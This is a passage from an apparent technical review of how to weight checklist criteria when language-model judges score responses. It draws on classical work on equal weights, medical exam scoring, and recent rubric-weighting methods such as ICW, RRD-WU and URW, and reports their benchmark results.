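Psychologists studied the same problem decades ago when predicting outcomes such as success in graduate school from test scores and grades. The standard method was regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the outcome in a sample. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, credits Wilks with showing in 1938 that, with enough positively correlated predictors, almost any weights lead to the same prediction.

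In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth calculated the lowest possible correlation between equally weighted scores and correctly weighted ones. Its square is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*, as reported in McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978). The earlier formula gives the same value when a single criterion has all the weight, as in the last row of the table.

Wainer explains why moderately wrong weights reduce predictive accuracy so little. Suppose the best coefficient for a predictor is 0.9 and somebody uses 0.8 instead. When the variables are standardised, the loss is the square of the error, which is 0.01, or 1% of the variance in the outcome. Wainer then takes *k* unrelated predictors whose best coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces them all with 0.5. He puts the expected loss at under *k*/96 of the variance, but he omits a division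 by the width of the interval, and the correct figure is *k*/48. With three predictors, the loss is therefore about 6% instead of 3%, which is still modest.

Equal weights also have the advantage that nobody has to estimate them. Regression fits some of the noise in its sample, and a few unusual cases can distort the weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares the correlations between predictions and outcomes in several studies:

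| What the studies predicted | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, original cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The random weights had the right signs but arbitrary sizes. In the third study, they still did about as well as regression when regression had to predict new cases, and equal weights did better than both.

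Regression clearly beat equal weights for the patients, where it had 78 cases for each of its 11 predictors. For the students' grades it had only nine per predictor. Dawes says regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. This is only a rule of thumb, as the faculty ratings show. The researchers estimated those weights from half the students, about 18 for each of three predictors, and equal weights still did better. A checklist written for a single prompt may have ten criteria and only a handful of rated responses.

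Einhorn and Hogarth would give up equal weights when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer disagrees, because he thinks even perfect weights improve the scores only a little. The results for the patients support Einhorn and Hogarth, since a rise from 0.34 to 0.46 is a useful improvement.

### When the argument fails

The case for equal weights assumes that the predictors aren't negatively correlated. McClelland argues that this assumption usually fails when people choose the best of several options. People don't need weights to reject an option that is worse than another in every respect. The remaining options each do better on some things and worse on others, which makes the correlations negative.

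Negative correlations between criteria can make weighted and unweighted scores differ greatly. For two attributes with a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, McClelland calculates that equally weighted scores account for only 12.4% of the variance in the true values. Longer checklists can't have such strong negative correlations between all their criteria, but weaker ones can still have a large effect. With ten criteria and weights of 1 and 3, lowering the correlation between each pair of criteria from 0 to −0.1 reduces the correlation between weighted and unweighted scores from 0.89 to 0.52.

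Dawes and McClelland discuss the Denver police department's choice of a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh a bullet's ability to stop an attacker against the injuries it causes, so two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested equal weights. The city council accepted the resulting bullet, which was better than the old one on both counts. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could be the best choice, whatever the weights, and that the choice among those three depended heavily on the weights. For someone who gave stopping power 70% of the weight, the bullet chosen with equal weights was worth 0.45 and the best one 0.70. Both are right, since the new bullet beat the old one under any weights but was the best available only under some.

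Exact weights matter less than their order. In another of McClelland's examples, the options lie on a circular arc, so that each further gain on one attribute means a larger loss on the other, and the true weights are again 0.75 and 0.25. The best option under equal weights is worth 90% of the true best. Swapping the weights loses 40% of the value, but any weight from 0.6 to 0.9 on the more important attribute loses at most 5%. McClelland also describes an automobile club's comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes. The car that came first under equal weights was worth 59 points under the club's own weights, while the club's favourite was worth 68. The favourite also came first under weights based only on the order of importance.

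Checklist criteria can be negatively correlated too. One may ask for thorough detail and another for fewer than 150 words. Negative correlations can also arise among a model's drafts if each meets eight of ten criteria, because one draft can then do better than another on one criterion only by doing worse on a different one. Equal weights separate these drafts well from poor ones, but they can't help choose among them.

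### Evidence from medical exams

Medical schools have used checklists for decades in the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), where students perform practical tasks at different stations. Some checklists give more points for important steps. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* describes a veterinary school's suturing checklist that gives 1 point for holding the instruments correctly, 2 for placing the knots beside the wound gap, and 3 for keeping everything sterile. Difficult steps get an extra point, so the weights reflect difficulty as well as importance.

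Sandilands, Gotzmann and colleagues (2014), in *Weighting checklist items and station components on a large-scale OSCE*, rescored three rounds of a Canadian licensing exam with four weighting schemes. The simpler schemes gave similar reliability and pass rates, and few candidates moved between pass and fail. The researchers concluded that experts could spend their time better on other parts of the exam.

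In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) rescored a 13-station final-year exam with every item worth one point instead of its weighted value, and recalculated the pass marks. The overall result changed for only eight students, or 3%. Five passed under the simpler scheme but failed under the weighted one, and three did the opposite, so the pass rate was almost the same under both (89.7% simple, 88.9% weighted). But Homer and colleagues estimate that these eight made up about 30% of the students near the pass mark. In an earlier year the figure was 28%.

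The 30% probably overstates the effect of weights, because the simple scheme also removed partial credit. For example, exploring the strain on a patient's carer originally earned 0, 2 or 4 points, depending on how well the student did it. In the simple scheme, it earned a point only at the highest level. A student with many half-completed tasks could therefore fail even if the relative weights had stayed the same.

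The study also can't show which decisions were right. Homer and colleagues favour the original weights partly because those scores matched the examiners' overall grades slightly better (a median R² of 0.53 versus 0.51) and were slightly more reliable (0.69 versus 0.68). Somewhat stronger support comes from *A comparison of alternative item weighting strategies on the data gathering component* (Kahraman, Clauser and Margolis, 2008), which compared experts' weights with alternatives on the clinical exam for US medical licensing. According to Homer and colleagues, scores with the experts' weights were more closely related to other measures, such as clinical knowledge, than equally weighted scores were.

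### Weight on paper and weight in effect

A criterion that every response meets can't affect their order, even if its weight is 10, because it adds the same amount to every score. The same is true of a criterion that every response fails.

More generally, if a share *p* of responses meet a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdict is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 when half the responses meet it and 0.14 when 98% do. Multiplying this by the weight gives how much the criterion spreads the scores. Equal weights therefore don't give criteria equal influence, and a criterion with a weight of 3 that 98% of responses meet spreads the scores less (0.42) than one with a weight of 1 that half of them meet (0.50). The classical studies avoided this problem by standardising the predictors first, and Dawes calls equal weighting of quantities such as test scores and grade averages "nonsensical"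 without that step.

Standardising the verdicts on a checklist would be a mistake, though, if it made rare failures too important. Dividing each verdict by its standard deviation would make a criterion that 98% of responses meet count 3.6 times as much as an equally weighted one that half of them meet, only because failures are rare. A criterion with little influence on the overall ranking also still adds its full weight to the difference in scores when only one of two responses fails it, so a criterion that detects dangerous doses is worth keeping even if only 2% of medical answers recommend one.

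In MBABench-2.0, finance experts reduce the weights of nine criteria by what they call a discrimination discount. They keep each category's total weight fixed, so the other criteria in a category gain the weight that its discounted criteria lose. If every spreadsheet meets a discounted criterion, the discount makes differences on the other criteria in that category count for more.

Leaving out an item gives it a weight of zero, and this can improve a test. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, had four clinicians pick out the items that help distinguish between a case's possible diagnoses, then compared scores based on these items with scores based on the full checklists for 155 medical students. The average item on the short lists separated stronger students from weaker ones better (a discrimination of 0.42 compared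 with 0.28), and reliability rose from 0.80 to 0.92. Shorter tests are normally less reliable, so the items the clinicians left out must have added a lot of noise.

### When the judge is surer of some criteria

The judge can also make equally weighted criteria count unequally, which Fan and colleagues call *reward gain imbalance*. A criterion's *gain* is the judge's average score on it for responses that actually meet it, minus the average for responses that don't. Meeting a criterion with weight *w* and gain *g* raises the expected total by *w* × *g*.

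With yes/no verdicts, the gain is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A judge that gives a yes to 95% of the responses that meet a criterion and 5% of those that don't has a gain of 0.90. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gain is 0.30, and the criterion has a third as much influence as with the first judge. Random verdicts have a gain of 0, so the criterion adds only noise to the score.

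Multiplying the weight by the gain and by the spread of the true verdicts gives a rough measure of a criterion's real influence. With some invented but plausible figures for the rice checklist, the weights can look very different:

| Criterion | Weight | Share that meet it | Gain | Weight × gain × spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 5 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cites a source | 2 | 98% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
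| Ends with a friendly close | 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The correct answer has five times the weight of the friendly close, but here it has less than twice the influence. Citing a source has about half as much influence as the friendly close.

Fan and colleagues mostly study scores with no upper limit, calculated as the difference between the judge's log probabilities for "yes" and "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain on PointRubric was 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Gains for plain yes/no verdicts also varied, averaging 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37.

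To see how this affects rankings, they divide the difference between two responses' scores into three parts. The first is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. The second comes from the unequal gains, and the third from the judge's remaining errors. Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5, an average of 10. One response meets the second and third criteria, and another meets only the first. If there are no remaining errors, the first part favours the response that meets more criteria by 10/3. The second part favours the other response by 20/3, so the response that meets fewer criteria wins by 10/3.

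Fan and colleagues counted a pair as correctly ranked if the response that truly met more criteria had the higher score. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured that response, and 86.4% when they favoured the other. These percentages measure how well the scores reflect the true number of criteria met, not whether people would prefer the response.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true verdicts, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, and the share of groups of responses in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric. On a second dataset, with the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. A criterion with a small gain is often one that the judge can't assess well, and rescaling amplifies the judge's errors along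 with the gain. Some of the inequality in gain is therefore useful, because it gives less influence to less reliable verdicts.

Their own method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it divides the scores into a low and a high cluster and takes the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median, and lowers any score above the upper median to that one. No single criterion can then separate two responses by more than the distance between the medians. The gains in pairwise accuracy were small, from 93.5% to 94.4% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 96.9% to 97.0% with Qwen3.6-27B.

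The effect was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, keeping the weights equal and changing only how they transformed the judge's scores. On WritingBench, which is graded by another model, the untrained model scored 43.3. Training raised this to 45.8 with the original scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with the limits on extreme scores.

They also tested whether the official weights of 3 and 1 helped to reproduce a ranking based on those same weights. Even with this target, the official weights had no consistent advantage over equal weights. Across two judges and five ways of transforming the scores, they put more groups in exactly the right order in four cases, fewer in four and the same number in two. All the differences were under two percentage points. Tripling a weight also triples the effect of the judge's mistakes on that criterion, which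 can cancel the benefit of having the right weight.

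## Do weights set without human ratings improve on equal weights?

Weights that a model or a formula sets without human ratings of responses usually improve slightly on equal weights, raising pairwise accuracy by one to three percentage points in most tests. Asking a model for a number for each criterion can add almost nothing, while comparing criteria in pairs or discounting criteria that overlap works better. The largest gains come from a method that ignores how important each criterion is and gives less weight to verdicts that the judge is unsure of.

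### Asking an expert or a model

Experts can set the weights by hand, as physicians did with HealthBench's points. An expert may know things that a model doesn't, such as which symptom makes a case urgent, but someone has to pay an expert to weight each new checklist. There is little direct evidence on whether expert points bring checklist scores closer to human preferences. In the medical exams discussed above, scores with expert weights agreed only slightly better with the examiners' overall grades than equally weighted scores did. Yang and colleagues compared eight weighting methods with equal weights, but they removed any weights that came with their checklists, so their results don't show whether expert weights help. They warn that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

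Having a model set the weights is much cheaper than having people do it. The simplest method is to show the model the prompt and the whole checklist and ask for a numerical weight for each criterion, so it has to compare all the criteria in one answer. Research that Yang and colleagues cite found that models give inconsistent numerical ratings, and that when they rate several qualities together, the first ratings influence the later ones.

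One easy way to make such weights steadier is to ask for a few levels instead of numbers, such as the "essential", "important" and "optional" used by Gunjal and colleagues. Another is to ask for the numbers several times and average them.

### Comparing criteria two at a time

Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which Yang and colleagues propose, sets weights by comparing criteria two at a time. A model receives the prompt and the full checklist with two criteria highlighted, and picks the one that should carry more weight, or neither. Its instructions rank anything the prompt explicitly demands above general quality, and a specific requirement above a vague or duplicate one. The model doesn't receive the responses or the verdicts.

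Models tend to favour the option listed first, so ICW prompts the model with each pair of criteria in both orders. If both answers name the same criterion, that criterion gets a fixed ratio *α*, greater than 1, and the other gets 1/*α*. Otherwise, both get 1.

Take three of the criteria for Dana's email and let *α* be 3. Suppose the model consistently puts the deadline above the boiler, the boiler above politeness, and the deadline above politeness. Each entry in this matrix compares the criterion in the row with the one in the column:

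| | Deadline | Boiler | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boiler | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Polite | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

No set of weights fits all of this exactly. The deadline should weigh nine times as much as politeness (3 × 3), but the matrix puts it at three. ICW finds a compromise with the matrix's *principal eigenvector*. These are the weights that keep the same proportions when the matrix multiplies them:

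*a*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₖ*w*ₖ = *λ* × *w*ᵢ for every criterion *i*

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the entry in row *i* and column *j*, *K* is the number of criteria, and *λ* is the same number for every row. A criterion gains more weight from beating an important criterion than from beating a minor one. To calculate the weights, one can start with equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale them to add up to 1, and repeat. The first round gives 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, and after a few more rounds the weights settle at 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. The deadline then counts about twice as much as the boiler and four times as much as politeness. Dana's email, which meets the last two criteria but not the first, scores 0.42 on these three, compared with 0.67 under equal weights.

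The value of *λ* shows how badly the judgements conflict. It equals *K* when they fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. In the example it is 3.14. ICW converts it into the same consistency ratio that He and colleagues use:

consistency ratio = (*λ* − *K*) / (*K* − 1), divided by the average of that quantity for random matrices of the same size

For three criteria the random average is 0.58, so the ratio is 0.07/0.58 = 0.12. If the model had put politeness above the deadline and left its other two answers unchanged, the three judgements would be circular, and the eigenvector would give all three criteria the same weight. *λ* would be 4.33 and the ratio 1.15.

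If the ratio is above a threshold *τ*, ICW prompts the model to compare every pair again, showing it its earlier answers and reasons. ICW keeps the new matrix only if the ratio has fallen. Some inconsistency remains even when the model ranks the criteria sensibly, because every win counts as the same *α*. Yang and colleagues prove that this never changes the order of the weights.

The fixed ratio also limits how unequal the weights can become. The heaviest weight can be at most *α*² times the lightest, or nine times in the example, so enough minor criteria can still outweigh one that people consider all-important.

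Setting the weights this way takes many queries. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, which means 90 questions, or 180 if the model has to revise its answers. With GPT-4.1, setting the weights took an average of 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. However, the weights depend only on the prompt and the checklist, so they can be set once and reused for any number of responses.

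### Six benchmarks with the same verdicts

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of response pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the verdicts and GPT-4.1 set the weights. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights could cause a difference. The "levels" column uses the method of Gunjal and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Equal weights | Direct numbers | Levels | ICW |
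|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 169 | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | about 620 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 387 | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 456 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 480 | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

ICW beat equal weights on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and by 2.6 on average. Results with direct numbers ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.8, and the average gain was only 0.2. Levels gained 1.5 points on average, as did averaging repeated sets of numbers. Asking a model once for importance levels can therefore provide more than half of ICW's improvement at a small fraction of the cost.

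Yang and colleagues don't say how many pairs they used. Five of the pair counts in the table come from *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, and the accuracies are consistent with these counts. The JudgeBench count is the number of pairs that He and colleagues used.

Some of the gains are small. ICW got five more pairs right out of 169 on ResearchQA, and six more out of 456 on the hard chat questions. Only pairs whose order changes affect these gains. Suppose the weights reverse 10% of the pairs, and each reversal is as likely to be wrong as right. The net result would then typically vary by about four pairs in either direction on ResearchQA and about seven on hard chat, so neither gain is strong evidence by itself that the weights help. The result on precise instructions would also vary by about seven pairs, but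 ICW gained 20 there. Over all six benchmarks, ICW gained about 83 pairs and the typical variation would be 18, so the overall improvement on equal weights is very unlikely to be luck.

It may still be too high, because Yang and colleagues chose *α* and *τ* separately for each benchmark. They don't mention using separate data to choose them, and if they picked the values that did best on the test pairs, the comparison is biased towards ICW. The value of *α* seems to matter little. Averaged over four benchmarks, ICW beat the best competing method at every value they tried from 2 upwards.

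The threshold could matter more. A high enough threshold switches revision off, so picking the best threshold can only raise the reported accuracy. Without any revision, ICW's average gain over equal weights falls to 1.9 points, and on hard chat it does slightly worse than equal weights. The average gain is still useful, but it is only 0.4 points larger than the gain from importance levels.

The separate questions seem to help. When the model compared all the pairs in a single query for each order, the average gain over equal weights was only 0.9 points, even with revision.

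With the same GPT-4.1 weights and four other judges, ICW beat equal weights in 23 of 24 cases, though the gains were often smaller than with the original judge. The average gain was 1.0 point with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and between 1.5 and 2.3 points with the other three. On RubricBench, the largest benchmark, the gains were 0.4 to 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the original judge. The choice of model for setting the weights mattered less than the choice of judge, and weights from GPT-4.1-mini still gave an average gain of 2.1 points.

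Only some of these benchmarks measure what people prefer. JudgeBench tests correctness, and the precise-instructions set, where ICW gained most, tests whether a response obeys exact constraints. Weights should help on that set because the prompt shows which criteria are essential. ResearchQA and RubricBench have human preference labels, but ResearchQA is very small, and the gain on RubricBench shrank with other judges.

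Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on scores with equal weights and with ICW weights. The table shows the benchmark results after adjustment for answer length (AlpacaEval) and style (Arena-Hard):

| Model | AlpacaEval: equal | ICW | Arena-Hard: equal | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1 | 23.5 | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 37.7 | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.7 | 46.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

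ICW did better in every comparison. But GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the benchmarks, so part of the improvement may come from training the models on the criteria that GPT-4.1 weights most heavily.

### Criteria that repeat each other

Criteria may need unequal weights because they overlap, as well as because they differ in importance. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, three criteria all reward the same recommendation, so a response that makes it gets credit three times and beats a more informative response that explains both benefits and drawbacks. Each of the three criteria may be important, so a model that rates them one by one might not detect the overlap.

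Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, deal with this by looking at how verdicts vary together. Their method of writing criteria is called RRD, and the weights that go with it are *whitened uniform* weights, or RRD-WU. The method estimates the covariance matrix *Σ* of the verdicts from responses that nobody has rated. It then transforms the verdicts into new quantities that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and weights those quantities equally. For the original criteria this amounts to:

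weights = *Σ*^(−1/2) × (1, 1, …, 1)

Suppose three criteria have the same variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with either. The method gives them weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. As the correlation between the first two approaches 1, their combined weight falls towards 1.4 times that of the third. With equal weights it would be twice that of the third, so the method reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

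The argument for these weights starts from the chance of ranking a pair wrongly. Shen and colleagues show that an upper limit on this chance falls as the following ratio rises:

(*w*₁*μ*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*μ*ₖ)² / (variance of the weighted errors)

Each *μ* measures how well a criterion's verdict predicts which response is better. One could calculate the best weights directly from the *μ* values, but estimating those values requires human preferences. Shen and colleagues instead assume that the useful information is spread over many criteria, with none dominant. This is plausible for tasks such as creative writing, but not for questions with one correct answer. Where one criterion dominates, they recommend model-assigned weights.

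The formula also gives an uncorrelated criterion a weight of 1 divided by its standard deviation, so one that seven of eight responses meet counts 1.5 times as much as one that four of eight meet. This gives rare failures too much weight, as standardising verdicts does. Small samples make this worse. Shen and colleagues generate eight sample responses per prompt when they write the criteria, and end up with about 20 criteria. Eight responses are too few to determine all the correlations among 20 criteria, so the formula can't be calculated without some adjustment.

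Despite these weaknesses, the method worked well in their tests:

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | RRD-WU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

The JudgeBench results cover only 350 pairs, so 3.3 points is about 12 pairs. PPE is far more informative because it contains 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The 2.5-point gain on PPE is about 255 pairs, much more than chance could explain. This gain is the best evidence that weights set without human ratings can bring checklist scores closer to ordinary people's preferences.

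Model-assigned weights also gained 1.4 to 2.4 points here, a better result than Yang and colleagues got with direct numerical weights. The length of the checklists may be one reason. A list of 20 criteria, many split off from broader ones, probably contains more items that a model can recognise as minor.

### A test where extra weighting didn't help

Qian and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about RRD-WU. As part of the study that introduced ARTS-Hybrid, they kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined them. In the "flat" version, a model gave every criterion an importance from 1 to 5, and the score was the weighted average. The "tree" version grouped the criteria under broader qualities and combined the scores level by level. Qian and colleagues then added RRD-WU to both:

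| Combination rule | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, importance 1–5 | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat with RRD-WU | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree with RRD-WU | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The largest gain from any addition was 0.27 points. The percentages fit a set of 750 RubricBench pairs that the study uses elsewhere. If that set was used here, the gain is two pairs and the 1.00-point loss with the other judge is seven or eight, which isn't good evidence that RRD-WU does harm.

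Qian and colleagues conclude that the way of combining the scores adds little, and that the design of the criteria matters more. But their simplest version already used importance weights, and two further refinements brought no measurable improvement. The experiment didn't compare importance weights with equal weights, so it can't show that weighting is useless.

This difference in baseline also explains much of the apparent conflict with Shen and colleagues. In their results, RRD-WU gained 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights but only 0.9 to 1.3 over model-assigned weights. On 750 pairs, a gain of about one point would be seven or eight pairs, too few to detect reliably.

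How the criteria were written probably matters as well. RRD makes long checklists by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones, and scores on the parts of one broad criterion are likely to be correlated. A filter removes obvious duplicates, but a lot of correlation can remain for the weights to correct. Experts wrote RubricBench's criteria as separate requirements, which should leave less to correct. The ICW study supports this explanation. When it tested RRD-WU against equal weights on RubricBench, the gain was 0.9 points, the smallest of the six, compared with up to 2.7 points elsewhere and 1.7 on average.

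The tree version has a different weakness. If a checklist has two branches of equal weight, one with a single criterion and the other with four, the single criterion gets half the total weight and each of the others gets an eighth, regardless of their importance. This may be why the tree did worse with both judges, though only the loss with Llama, about 12 or 13 pairs, is clear.

### When the judge is unsure

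An important criterion is of little use if the judge can't tell whether a response meets it. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with an anxious user who asks for help with an interview. One response is warm, the other is correct but curt, and people prefer the warm one. The judge wrongly credits the curt response with an empathetic tone, and the curt response therefore wins 4/5 to 3/5. Giving empathy a higher weight would only increase the effect of this mistake.

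In Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), the judge answers six differently worded versions of the same question. If the answer changes with the wording, it probably isn't reliable. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the share of dissenting answers determines the verdict's weight.

To turn dissent into a weight, URW compares it with the judge's record on about 2,000 verdicts for which the correct answer is known. For each of these, the error is the gap between the judge's average answer and the correct one. If five of six wordings give "yes" and the right answer is yes, the error is 1/6. If the right answer is no, the error is 5/6. A new verdict with a dissenting share *d* gets this weight:

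weight = (1 + number of known verdicts with an error of at least *d*) / (1 + number of known verdicts)

When all six answers agree, *d* is 0, and the weight is 1 because every error is at least 0. Suppose 300 of 2,000 known verdicts have an error of 1/6 or more. A new verdict with one dissenting answer then gets a weight of 301/2,001 = 0.15. A good judge makes few errors, so even one dissenting answer can remove most of a verdict's weight, and URW comes close to counting only unanimous verdicts.

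Each weight applies to the verdict on one response, so the same criterion can count fully for response A and hardly at all for response B. Suppose both responses clearly meet four of five criteria. A clearly fails the fifth and scores 4/5 = 0.80. B also gets a "no" on the fifth, but with one dissenting answer, so that criterion's weight is only 0.15 and B scores 4/4.15 = 0.96. This is reasonable if the judge may be wrong about B. But it could also favour vague responses, if their failures tend to be harder to identify than those of clear ones.

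The method guarantees mathematically that correct verdicts will rarely get low weights, provided that the new cases resemble the known ones. For example, the probability that a verdict is correct and also gets a weight of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. As Pan and colleagues point out, the method doesn't guarantee that wrong verdicts will get low weights. If the judge gives the same wrong answer to all six wordings, the mistake gets full weight.

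They tested URW on five of the six benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, with three newer judges. These are the gains over equal weights in percentage points:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| ResearchQA | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

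The average gain is 4.7 points, considerably more than with importance weights. The 13.4-point gain is unusually large because DeepSeek V4 Pro started from only 62.5% accuracy on precise instructions, whereas GLM 5.3 started from 73.0%. URW mostly closed the gap between the two models.

Some of the gain comes from better verdicts, since a majority of six answers is more reliable than a single answer. Pan and colleagues separated this effect from that of the weights by also scoring the majority verdicts with equal weights. Majority voting accounts for about a quarter of the average gain, and the weights account for the other 3.5 points. The weights helped in all 15 cases, by between 1.3 and 7.7 points. URW also helped when a model wrote weaker checklists for two of the benchmarks.

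These results fit Fan and colleagues' finding that giving less reliable verdicts less influence helps. The judge's mistakes may also partly explain why importance weights help so little.

Training with URW also produced better models. Qwen 3 8B won 76.5% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard after training with URW, compared with 61.9% after training with equal weights. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, its accuracy was 65.7% with URW and 55.1% with equal weights. The GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple choice, so a judge's preferences can't have affected that result.

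URW's drawback is that it needs six queries for each criterion of each response, whereas ICW sets its weights once per prompt. Choosing among eight drafts with a ten-item checklist would take 480 queries instead of 80. A single query can provide some of the same information if the judge's probabilities of "yes" and "no" are available, but Pan and colleagues designed URW for judges where they aren't. ICW and URW address different problems, so an evaluator could multiply one weight by the other, but neither study tests this.

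### CheckEval's experiment with weights

In the CheckEval study, Lee and colleagues tried weights derived from human ratings, then went back to equal weights. They fitted a linear regression to 20% of the SummEval data to estimate how much each checklist question should count, and repeated this with five random samples. Their result is sometimes taken as a reason to doubt weights in general, but it may not apply to weights set without human ratings.

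The weights raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings for only two of the twelve judges. For Gemma2-9B it rose from 0.42 to 0.46, and for Llama 3.1 70B it rose by less than the variation between samples. It fell for the other ten, most sharply for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.43 to 0.38. The average over the twelve judges fell from 0.481 to 0.472.

The regressions probably had too little data to work well. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, so each sample contained 320, and CheckEval has between 23 and 35 questions for each quality. Even with a separate regression for each quality, that is only 9 to 14 rated summaries per question, fewer than the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommends. Many of the questions are also variations on one another, which makes it hard to estimate each one's weight by regression.

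## Do weights fitted to human ratings do better?

Weights fitted to human judgements can beat equal weights when many rated responses share the same criteria. In one test on writing for online shops, fitted weights raised agreement with people from 82.5% to 89.0%. Fitting is less dependable when every prompt has its own checklist, because there are then only a few rated responses for estimating each weight.

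### Working backwards from human judgements

Fitting uses responses that people have already judged. It takes the checklist verdicts on those responses as inputs and finds the weights that best reproduce the human ratings or preferences. For ratings, the simplest method is linear regression, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

Rao and Callison-Burch used regression to estimate how many points each criterion was worth in a set of graded student answers, given only the total marks and the yes/no verdicts. On three of four questions, the regression explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks, with weights close to 1 or 2 points. On the fourth, where graders had given some marks that no set of weights could reproduce, it explained only 54%. They had adjusted about one mark in six by hand, and had given 13 students full marks without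 ticking any criteria because they judged those answers as a whole.

If people only chose between two responses, the usual tool is a logistic model of the differences between the verdicts:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is A's verdict minus B's, so it is 1, 0 or −1. In the rice example, only A gives the correct answer, both cite a source, and only B meets the three minor criteria. With weights of 2.0 for correctness, 0.8 for the source, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the rest, *x* is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and the probability that people prefer A is 0.73. The source has no effect because both responses cite one. Fitting finds the weights that make people's actual choices most probable. If people had mostly chosen responses like B, correctness would get a lower weight.

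*PReMISE* (2026) fits a logistic model to 1,000 comparisons and penalises large weights to guard against fitting noise (*overfitting*). It then measures accuracy on comparisons left out of the fit. Without this test, high accuracy may only mean that the weights fit that particular sample.

Decision trees and small neural networks can represent rules that a weighted sum can't. For example, a tree might predict a low grade whenever the answer is wrong, and take the source into account only when the answer is right. But both usually need more data than a weighted sum, and neither provides one fixed weight per criterion that a reader could check.

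### A separate fit for each prompt

RocketEval normally averages a small judge's probabilities with equal weights, but a second version fits a predictor for each prompt. Wei and colleagues used *extremely randomized trees*, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees with partly random splits. They chose it because they expected to have few rated responses.

They also limited the influence of the trees with a blend:

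final score = (1 − *α*) × equal-weight score + *α* × score from the trees

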